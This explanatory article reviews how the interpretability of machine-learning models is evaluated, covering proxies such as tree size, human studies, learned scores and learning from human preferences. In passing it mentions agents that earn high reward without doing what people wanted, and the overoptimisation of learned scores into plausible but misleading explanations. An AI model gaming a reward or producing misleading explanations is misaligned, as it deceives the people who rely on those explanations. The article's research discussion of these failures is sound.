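# Learning from human feedback to evaluate the interpretability of machine learning models

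## What is being judged when a model is called interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a given group of people can understand a model, directly or through explanations, for a given purpose. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to data, such as a program that takes a loan applicant's details and returns a yes or a no. An explanation is anything shown to people to help them understand the model or one of its outputs. There is no agreed formula for measuring interpretability because it depends on who needs to understand the model and what they need to do. One approach is to show people explanations, record their answers to questions about them, and fit a score that predicts how they would answer about new explanations.

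"Interpretable" has never had a settled definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviews the reasons researchers give for wanting interpretable models, including trust, fairness and the search for causes, and concludes that the term covers several distinct ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They trace the need for it to goals that nobody can fully write down. For example, a bank cannot list every way a loan model might be unfair, so somebody has to look at how the model reaches its decisions. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need this inspection, because its makers can test it thoroughly.

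Whether a model is interpretable also depends on the reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that a machine learning practitioner may be able to understand a small Bayesian network, while a lay person may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted factors.

### Two trees of equal accuracy

A decision tree puts each case through a series of tests that ends in a prediction. Suppose a researcher has two equally accurate trees that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The small tree has nine nodes, of which four are tests and five are endpoints. The four tests check age, education, marital status and investment income. The two-feature tree has fifteen nodes, but its seven tests check only age and weekly working hours. Which tree is easier to use?

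The small tree scores better if we count nodes, and the other scores better if we count features. Researchers use such counts as proxies for interpretability, meaning stand-ins that a computer can calculate without people. Another proxy is path length, the number of tests between the top of the tree and an endpoint. Lipton points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of its paths, so a tree that is hard to understand as a whole may still be quick to apply to one case. Someone auditing a tree for unfair rules has to study all of it, while someone checking a single person's result only has to follow one path.

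In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained many decision trees, kept those above an accuracy threshold, and timed machine learning researchers as they worked out a tree's predictions by hand. They used the times to choose which tree to try next. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, and on one with the fewest features for census data. These results only hint that the kind of tree people find easier depends on the data, because nine people judged each mushroom tree and seven each census tree, and the differences were not statistically significant.

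### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

A person can read either tree directly. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical weights, so its users need an added, or "post-hoc", explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should instead use models that people can read. Lipton doubts that the type of model determines whether people can read it, since a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that somebody still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". The distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanations matters less for evaluation, where Doshi-Velez and Kim want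 tests that depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether it is the model itself or something added later.

Added explanations take several forms:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.
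- A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the regions where a change would most affect the output.
- A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. The example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) is a loan applicant refused at an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan at £45,000.
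- A concept-based explanation uses an idea that people already have in place of raw inputs, as when Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the presence of stripes.

Language models can also give reasons in ordinary prose, and researchers write short descriptions of what a single neuron in a network responds to, such as the word "blue".

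An explanation can be correct and still leave its reader with false beliefs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that $20,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is two years older. But if the bank's model is complex enough, it may reject her in both cases, even though the explanation was correct.

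### Faithful, plausible, or merely predictable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors conflate the two, which they say would be dangerous if, for example, a judge relied on a convincing but false explanation of why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output from an input and an explanation.

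A deliberately bad image classifier shows the differences among all three. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. Different explanations could be given for why it labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf".

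If a classifier labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture, a heatmap over the snow is faithful. It has little plausibility, because snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, but a reader who takes it seriously can predict the classifier's answer for the next picture. A heatmap over the muzzle and ears would look sensible but be unfaithful, and a reader who believed it would wrongly expect the classifier to answer "husky" for the next husky in snow. A printout of every weight in the network is completely faithful but useless to a person trying to predict anything. A caption that reads "output: wolf" lets the reader name the output every time but contains no information about how the classifier arrived at it.

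The absurd explanation was the useful one in this case. After seeing the explanations, the number of graduate students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

Real evaluations have the same problem as the caption. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) observes that many explanations reveal the model's output outright, which makes predicting it trivial. It proposes letting people study explanations of some cases, testing them on other cases, and comparing their accuracy with their accuracy before they saw any explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models did the predicting and generic labels hid the names of the classes. An "explanation" that merely named the predicted class beat every concept-based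 method tested.

Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. The two income trees don't have this difficulty because each drawing is the model, so the only uncertainty is how well people can use them.

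### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much they involve people. An application-grounded evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses or, for the income trees, benefits officers using a tree to catch wrong predictions in their own files. It gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources. A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task and simplifies the rest so that lay people can take part. Volunteers might receive one person's details and a drawing of the tree, and say what the tree predicts. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a measure that a program can compute, such as the number of nodes in the tree.

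Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy for interpretability that it uses. According to *Position* (2026), researchers often skip this validation. The paper proposes treating a property such as sparsity (using few features) as a hypothesis about what helps people on a particular task. Such a hypothesis can fail. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that no computed metric or combination of metrics reliably matched people's ratings across datasets.

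Few papers on explainable AI include an evaluation with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on the subject. The wording of 253 suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) contained one. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss any study whose title and abstract did not use its terms. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had tested with users.

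Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several tests for the human-grounded level. In a binary forced choice, a person sees two explanations and picks the one they find better. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a participant might learn that someone is 45 and works 50 hours a week, follow the two-feature tree to an endpoint, and report the prediction, while the experimenter records the answer and the time it took. In a counterfactual version, the participant says what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. A participant's preference in a forced choice need not match their performance in forward simulation. They could prefer the look of the small tree and still be faster with the other.

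Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that data could reveal which factors make explanations interpretable. They imagine a large table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method. Each cell holds a measured result, such as how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Matrix factorisation could then give each task a short list of numbers *u*, and each method a list *v*, so that the product *u · v* is close to the measured result. If the fit is good, the numbers represent hidden factors that matter to interpretability, and they can predict which method would suit a task it hasn't been tried on. Online shops use a similar approach to predict what a customer will like.

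Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs a study in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore guess at the hidden factors, and simpler experiments could check these guesses. For the task, they propose the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. For the method, they propose the number and form of the "cognitive chunks", the basic units a reader has to handle. If a chunk is a feature, the income trees differ in this respect.

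### From answers to a learned score

A learned score is a more modest version of the same idea, built in three steps. First, researchers collect human feedback, which is data about explanations from people called raters. It may be stated (ratings, choices) or behavioural (response times, predictions, decisions). Next, the researchers fit a function that predicts this feedback from properties of the explanation. Finally, they apply the function to explanations that no rater has seen. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) does this for mathematical formulas, using a survey that includes multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

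For trees, the simplest such function might be

predicted seconds = *a* + *b* × nodes + *c* × features + *d* × path length,

with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* chosen to match the times that people actually took (other fitting methods allow more complicated shapes). Written this way, the difference from a proxy is easy to see. A researcher who ranks trees by node count alone has set *c* and *d* to zero without asking anybody. Once fitted, the learned score also runs without people, but its weights come from their answers, and fresh answers can show how wrong it is. It will never be perfect. People disagree with one another, and with themselves on different days, and the best agreement that any score could reach given this inconsistency is the noise ceiling.

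Researchers can use a learned score to compare explanations that already exist, such as the two income trees. They can also use it to produce explanations. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, shows where a score would fit in. To explain one output of a model *f*, LIME looks for a simple stand-in model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on similar inputs and Ω measures how complex *g* is, for example by its depth if it is a tree. Ω is a proxy. Put a learned score in its place, and people's answers begin to shape which explanations come out. Lage and colleagues did something close to this when they let response times steer their search for trees. When a learned score serves as the training target of another model, it goes by the name of reward model.

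Producing explanations requires a more accurate score than comparing them does. A score with moderate errors may still rank two given trees correctly, but a search through thousands of candidates will tend to find trees that the score overrates. If the search goes far enough, the score stops tracking what it was fitted to measure, a failure called overoptimisation. Lipton warned of a version of this in 2016, writing that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

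## Why do computable properties miss what people find interpretable?

A developer who wants a readable model usually starts by choosing something to count. For a decision tree, it may be the number of nodes or the depth, which is the length of the longest path. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the natural count is the number of nonzero weights. For a set of if-then rules, developers count the rules or measure their overlap, meaning how many cases fall under more than one rule. For a feature attribution, they use sparsity, which is high when only a few parts of the input get a number far from zero. For a topic model, which summarizes documents as lists of related words, a program can check how often the listed words occur together.

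These proxies are cheap enough to compute for thousands of candidate models, so developers often build them into training as a penalty. A common version for linear models is to minimise

prediction error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where the *w*s are the weights and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for smaller ones. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. When the error term is the negative log-likelihood of the data, this amounts to choosing the most probable model after starting from a prior belief, *p*(*M*) ∝ exp(−λ Σ|*w*|), that models with large weights are unlikely. Lage and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on the search for trees, use this correspondence to show what a proxy commits its user to. The developer has to write down a formula for interpretability before anybody has tried to read a model. That assumes that interpretability is a computable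 property of the model, and that the developer already knows which one.

The two income trees pose a problem for this assumption because node count and feature count rank them in opposite orders. A developer could reply that one of the two counts is the right measure. A more serious problem is that some readers reject the model that scores better on that measure.

### A specialist who wanted a bigger tree

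Lage and colleagues mention a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. They cite Lavrač's *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (1999). Lavrač took the case from an earlier paper by Ivan Bratko and describes one specialist.

A program called ASSISTANT learned decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases, then pruned them by cutting off branches that rested on unreliable data so that the trees would do better on new patients. The pruned trees were significantly more accurate than medical experts, but a specialist found many of them unnatural and complained that they "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained the pruning and encouraged the specialist to put some of the missing branches back. The specialist preferred the resulting trees, even though they were less accurate.

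The pruned tree was smaller and more accurate, but its intended reader liked it less. One opinion refutes the claim that a smaller tree is always more interpretable, but doesn't establish how often the claim fails. Lavrač adds that physicians frequently dislike pruned trees because the trees describe a patient with too few details to seem reliable, and that an expert had the same complaint about short diagnostic rules.

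In a second study by some of the same authors, *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification applied to diagnosis*, Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues used 118 records of sports injuries, each with 49 attributes. Their physician felt that the trees ignored important information about the patient. He preferred a naive Bayesian classifier, which lists how strongly every attribute counts for or against a diagnosis. But this classifier was also more accurate (69% against 63% for the best tree), and the physician was pleased with its accuracy, so we can't attribute his preference to the longer explanation alone.

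*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) tested single rules with more people, collecting nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 crowd workers. In the main comparison, each worker saw a short rule and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms, which the workers could understand but not check from memory. The study found no evidence that people preferred the shorter rules. In two of the four subjects, they leaned weakly towards the longer ones.

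However, these workers were judging plausibility, and a long rule can be more convincing without being easier to use. Timing people as they use explanations would help test whether longer ones are harder to use.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) timed people working through sets of if-then rules. The rules supposedly came from a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, a setting chosen so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some facts about an alien, the rules, a recommendation and a dictionary listing, for instance, which foods were grains. They then had to say whether the recommendation followed.

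Isaac Lage then joined the same team for a larger study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which kept this verification task and added two others. In the simulation task, participants made the recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it. The first study recruited 600 people and the second 900, but many failed the practice questions, leaving 452 and 367.

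Both studies varied the number of lines in the explanation, the number of terms in each rule's output, and how often the same input condition appeared. They also introduced new concepts, such as "windy" defined as "coughing or checking the news". A concept could be explicit, with its own line and name, or implicit, with the full definition written out wherever it was needed. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

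| Change to the rules | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term per output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of an input | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Concepts implicit instead of explicit | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

New concepts added the most time per unit. Over the whole range tested in 2019, going from one concept to five added about 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two alien domains that year, and the effect of repetition in neither. A proxy that gives every line the same weight would therefore underweight lines that define new concepts, which add the most time.

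The last row of the table fits less well with the idea that developers know in advance what to count. Lage and colleagues had predicted that naming a concept would save time, since a name shortens every rule that uses it, but naming made people slower in all four experiments. They suggest that the extra lines defining the concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, but they did not test this.

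The two studies also differ in how much time each extra line added, with more than three seconds in 2018 and about one second in 2019, even though they used nearly the same materials and the same kind of participants. The 2019 figure is an average over three tasks and the 2018 figure covers only one, which may account for some of the gap. Either way, a developer who took the weight for length from one study would be off by a factor of three in the other.

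Accuracy barely changed in either study. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead of causing more mistakes. However, there is some evidence that length can affect accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others on models that predict housing prices, in which people simulated a model less accurately when its explanation was longer or when they couldn't see the model's internals.

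### When the computed ranking is not the human one

Tree size and rule length at least measure how much a person has to read. Saliency maps have no such obvious measure, because every map of a given image has the same number of pixels. Researchers often score a map by covering part of the image and checking how well the network still performs. If the map has picked out the pixels that matter, the network should perform well with only those pixels.

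Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran this test on an emotion-recognition network and on people, using the same photographs of happy and angry faces. They applied three saliency methods to the network. The plain gradient method scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation trace the output back through the network by more elaborate rules. For each method, they showed only the highest-scoring pixels, starting with 5% of the image and rising in ten steps to 60%. At each step, 62 crowd workers said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they couldn't tell.

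The workers clearly did best with guided backpropagation, then with relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network itself did not consistently do best with any one method on the masked pictures, and at some mask sizes it did best with the plain gradient.

Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the computed metric does not represent what makes an explanation useful to people. Their result is narrower than that, since they tested one family of metrics on one task with ten photographs. There is also reason to expect the two rankings to differ. The computed test measures whether a map shows the pixels the network needs, which is closer to faithfulness, while the human test measures whether it shows the pixels a person needs to recognise a smile. A map that outlines the mouth could pass the human test even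 if the network relied on other pixels. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't use one ranking in place of the other.

### The task, the reader and the unstated rule

There are at least three separate reasons why a formula written in advance can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

How interpretable people find an explanation depends on the task. In the 2019 experiments of Lage and colleagues, people took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions about comparable rules. The change to the rules that slowed people most added about as much time. But the order of the effects stayed much the same across tasks, and new concepts slowed people down a lot whatever the question. These results suggest that a proxy could rank explanations correctly for several tasks of this kind, even if it predicted the wrong response times.

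Real-world tasks can have conflicting goals. Lage and colleagues cite work on clinical decision support by Adrian Bussone and others, who found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. More detail therefore helps if doctors are ignoring a good system, but is dangerous if they are following a bad one. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which 22 clinicians used a conversational AI system for lung disease. Decision trees required the least mental effort. Clinicians trusted highlighted text most, and more of them preferred it than any other format. The researchers detected no effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, but a study of 22 people may have been too small to detect one.

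Another reason is that interpretability depends on the reader, a factor the alien experiments deliberately removed. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish being able to apply a model from finding it consistent with what one already knows. Their example is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. It has one condition and anybody could use it, but no one who knows anything about weather would accept it. They also point out that a doctor and a patient may want different explanations of the same infection, the doctor in terms of medical conditions and the patient in terms of habits.

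A proxy that counts features ignores that people find some features easier to understand than others. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people to rate how understandable individual features were in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about detecting smokers from bodily measurements. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a longer list of informative ones. The two models had the same feature count, but people who saw their explanations side by side chose the ones that used the understandable features significantly more often than chance. A nurse would presumably understand more of the bodily measurements than these volunteers did, so a proxy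 that weighted features by understandability would need different weights for different readers.

The remaining reason is that people can recognise a good explanation without being able to state the rule they are using. If they could state it, a developer could interview a few readers and turn the rule into a formula. The rheumatism specialist knew that the pruned trees lacked something, but a programmer could not work out from "they should give more information" which branches to keep or when to stop adding them. Lage and colleagues compare interpretability to other problems where preferences are hard to express as a computable property and researchers have to learn them from people's choices.

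A result from the study by Rossberg and colleagues fits this account. Other participants rated the explanations one at a time on a questionnaire, and those from understandable features scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may be easier to pick the better of two explanations than to say how good either one is. But the two groups answered different questions, so the contrast could also come from one test being more sensitive than the other.

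### Properties that do predict what people choose

Defenders of proxies can accept all of this and still argue, in line with Doshi-Velez and Kim, that the problem is using proxies nobody has validated on people. The alien experiments offer them some encouragement. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were significant for recipes, medicines or both. Nineteen clearly ran in the same direction in both domains, and the other two were inconclusive in one domain. The researchers take this as a sign that general principles for designing explanations may exist.

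*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In their packing puzzle, a computer has to fit items of different sizes into bins of limited capacity to maximize the total size packed. Many such puzzles have several best solutions. The researchers showed people two best solutions to the same puzzle side by side and asked which was easier to understand. Both were equally good, so a preference could not reflect a difference in quality, as it might have with the sports physician.

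They computed three properties of each solution:

- Distance from a greedy method. The method takes the largest bin, puts in the largest item that fits, repeats until nothing more fits, and moves to the next bin. The score is the number of item placements that someone would have to add or remove to turn the solution into the greedy one.
- Complexity of the bins' contents. A probability model treats some bins as typical, chiefly those that hold few items and are nearly full or nearly empty. The score is the average of −ln *p* over the bins, so unusual contents count as complex.
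- Visual disorder. For a row of bins or items, this is 1 − |τ|, where τ measures how closely the row follows size order, in either direction. Bins of size 9, 7 and 4 score 0. In the order 7, 9, 4, one pair rises and two fall, so |τ| is 1/3 and the disorder is 2/3. The solution's score is the average for bins and items, weighted by how many there are of each.

All three properties predicted people's choices in the expected direction, across 1,668 judgments from 73 participants. An increase of one standard deviation in a solution's relative complexity reduced the odds of choosing it by 27% for distance from the greedy method, 21% for the bins' contents and 31% for visual disorder. When two solutions matched on all three properties, people picked the one on the right about 45% of the time. Making the right-hand solution one standard deviation more disordered lowered that share by 8.8 percentage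 points. The three odds ratios multiply to about 0.4, so people would pick the right-hand solution roughly a quarter of the time if it were one standard deviation worse on every property.

These effects are real, but together the properties explained only about 8% of the variance in people's choices. Pegler and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 88%, the share of participants who answered a set of linked comparisons consistently. For example, a consistent participant who found A easier than B and B easier than C also found A easier than C. This ceiling is only a rough guide, because a share of participants isn't directly comparable to a share of variance. Still, the gap is so wide that random answering is unlikely to explain all of it. Other properties probably matter, and so do differences between people, since accounting for those differences raised the explained variance to 20%.

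The evidence on speed was weaker. People decided about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference in distance from the greedy method, and the other two properties had no reliable effect. In an earlier exploratory study, all three had seemed to speed people up. Participants could also partly say what guided them. In written comments, they mentioned order, starting with the largest items, and how full the bins were, which roughly matches the three properties. The researchers read these comments informally and did not analyse them.

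The study's design limits how far these results generalize. The participants were online volunteers looking at one kind of puzzle in one kind of grid, with at most six bins and nine items. They said which solution was easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they understood it. Some may have chosen the tidier picture. Tidiness can't explain everything, because a solution's distance from the greedy method does not depend on how the picture is arranged, but a preference for solutions that resemble one's own way of packing might. The most direct use that Pegler and colleagues propose is to have a computer choose the simplest of several equally good solutions, where a wrong guess about interpretability would not reduce the solution's quality. Even these properties were developed with people's help, since the team refined them in the exploratory study, with 73 other participants, before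 fixing them for the test.

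## When is it better to measure a few people than to compute a proxy exactly?

Suppose a developer has 500 decision trees, all accurate enough, and wants the one that people can use most quickly. A program can count the nodes of every tree in a moment, but the smallest tree may not be the quickest to use. Timing people would measure speed of use directly, but it is impractical to time them on all 500 trees, and times from a few people on a few trees will be rough.

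### Goals that people can judge but not write down

The general argument for asking people comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, which can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It isn't clear how to compute success at either task from the robot's sensors, and an agent trained on a rough approximation often earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. But a person who watches two attempts can usually say which was better.

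Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it while more answers came in. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward formula for a backflip. On eight simulated robotics tasks that did have a formula, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the formula. In one of these tasks, raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their choices guided training better than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

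In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) name two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a program can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Both seem reasonable for interpretability, at least when the question is whether people can follow an explanation. The rheumatism specialist's complaint about pruned trees is an example of the second.

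Judgments about models take much more time, though. Christiano's raters needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison of two clips, while people in a pilot study by Lage and colleagues took about half a minute to work out a single prediction from a decision tree. One prediction also gives little information about the whole tree, so each person has to answer several questions about it. Because the answers take so long to collect, a developer needs to know how many are enough.

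### How many answers it takes to beat a proxy

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the true quality of the candidate models follows a normal distribution with variance *t*. One person's answer about a model equals its true quality plus a random error with variance *s*. If *n* people answer independently, the error of their mean has variance *s*/*n*, and the mean's correlation with true quality is

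√(*t* / (*t* + *s*/*n*)).

The proxy has a correlation *r* with true quality. It contains no random error, so computing it again or on more data won't raise *r*. When all these quantities are normally distributed, a developer who picks the candidate with the best measurement gets, on average, a true quality that rises in proportion to the measurement's correlation with the truth. Asking people is therefore better when *t*/(*t* + *s*/*n*) is greater than *r*², which rearranges to

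*n* > *r*²*s* / ((1 − *r*²)*t*).

Suppose the standard deviation of answers about the same model is three times that of the models' true values, so that *s* = 9*t*. The mean of more than three answers per model is then a better measure than a proxy with a correlation of 0.5. More than 38 answers per model are needed if the proxy's correlation is 0.9. The table also shows how often each proxy would rank the better of two randomly chosen models higher, which is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

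| Proxy's correlation with true quality | How often it picks the better of two models | Answers per model needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 39 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 84 |

The threshold is proportional to *s*/*t*. If answers varied only as much as the models do (*s* = *t*), five answers per model would beat a proxy with a correlation of 0.9. When the candidates are nearly alike, *t* is small, which raises the threshold for a given *r*, but *r* usually falls too. If the proxy equals true quality plus an error of its own with variance *b*, then *r*² = *t*/(*t* + *b*), and people do better when *n* > *s*/*b*, which is when averaging has made their error variance, *s*/*n*, smaller than the proxy's.

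The illustration is a special case of a formula that Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) use in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They study online product tests, where companies want to predict a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, and their formula allows a measurement to be both noisy and imperfectly aligned with the outcome. They conclude that no metric is best for every experiment, because low noise matters more in small experiments and close alignment matters more in large ones. People's answers can also be imperfectly aligned if raters share a bias, for example if they all judge tidy drawings to be easier than they are. The accuracy of their mean answer then also has a limit, which collecting more answers can't raise.

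Machine translation has enough human ratings to test this trade-off on real data. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) compared 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation, was about as good at picking the better system as 600 human judgments per system. A developer who could collect only 100 judgments per system would have done better to use BERTScore.

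However, BERTScore did much worse on summaries. After adjusting for noise in the human ratings, Wei and Jia estimate that it picked the wrong system in about 9% of translation pairs and 34% of summary pairs. The correlation *r* therefore depends on the task as well as the proxy, and a developer has to collect some human answers to find it. Few papers test explanations on people, so developers of explanations will rarely know *r* in advance.

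AI judges can also be consistent but wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five AI judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems. Two judges needed only 25 verdicts to match the human favourite reliably in 22 of the pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more in eight pairs. But another judge failed to match the human favourite in 16 pairs at any sample size tested.

It also takes fewer human judgments to beat a proxy than to establish which model is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a preference test needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is how far the true preference rate is from 50%. If 56% of people prefer one model, it takes about 731 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who only has to pick a tree can act on much weaker evidence than a researcher who wants to publish the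 comparison.

The number *n* is per model, so testing each of 500 trees separately would be impractical even with a low threshold. A learned score avoids this by using people's answers about some models to predict their answers about others. *AutoMetrics* (2025) reports that, in evaluating language systems, scores fitted to about 80 human-labelled examples improved the correlation with human ratings by up to a third over existing baselines.

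### A search steered by response times

The 2018 search by Lage and colleagues works this way. It looks for the model *M* that maximises

*p*(*X*|*M*) *p*(*M*),

where *X* is the data, *p*(*X*|*M*) measures how well the model fits the data, and *p*(*M*) is the prior, which Lage and colleagues measure with people instead of writing a formula for it. Because a computer can check accuracy almost for free, they deal with accuracy before they involve anybody.

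Lage and colleagues trained hundreds of decision trees for each dataset, varying settings such as maximum depth to make the trees differ. The accuracy threshold was 95% for the mushroom data, where a tree could reach 100%, and 80% for the census data, where the best trees reached 83%. In the formula, *p*(*X*|*M*) is the same for every model that clears the threshold and falls off smoothly below it. One reviewer, in the paper's published reviews, found this notation needlessly complicated and suggested simply requiring a minimum accuracy, which is what the search does in practice.

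For each input *x*, people's response times give a score:

score(*x*, *M*) = longest allowed time − mean response time,

or zero if the mean exceeds the longest allowed time. The prior *p*(*M*) is proportional to the average of this score over inputs. If the limit were 60 seconds and people took 12 seconds on average, the tree would score 48. The choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary, but as long as no mean time exceeds it, changing it doesn't alter the order of the trees. Lage and colleagues chose speed because they had no particular use for the models in mind, and they note that a developer could substitute another measure, such as how well people catch the model's errors.

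The same reviewer pointed out that the score ignores whether people answer correctly, so a tree that people misread quickly would count as highly interpretable. This was probably not a serious problem in the experiments that followed, where accuracy was always above 85%, but it could be with harder models.

For neural networks, Lage and colleagues test small trees that imitate the network near one input at a time, much as LIME does. A program generates 10,000 cases similar to the input and checks whether the network gives each of them the same output as the original. It then fits the simplest tree that predicts the result with at least 90% accuracy. If the network gives nearly all the cases the same output, a tree has nothing to separate, so the program gives the network the best possible score for that input, equivalent to a human response time of zero.

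A network can score well on the proxy because few inputs lie near the boundary between two outputs, even if nobody understands the network. Two reviewers of the paper by Lage and colleagues doubted this part of the method. One was not convinced that readable local trees make the underlying network interpretable, and the other noted that a model can be easy to explain around each input and still be opaque as a whole. Lage and colleagues never tested the network version on people.

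The last component, a Gaussian process, is used to choose which model to test next. This statistical method predicts the response time for an untested model from the times for similar models, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose it predicts 14 seconds for one tree, give or take 1, and 16 seconds for another, give or take 5. The search subtracts the uncertainty from each prediction and tests the tree with the lower result, here the second (11 seconds against 13). It therefore tries unfamiliar trees that might have very short response times, as well as trees similar to the best so far. After each test, it updates all the predictions.

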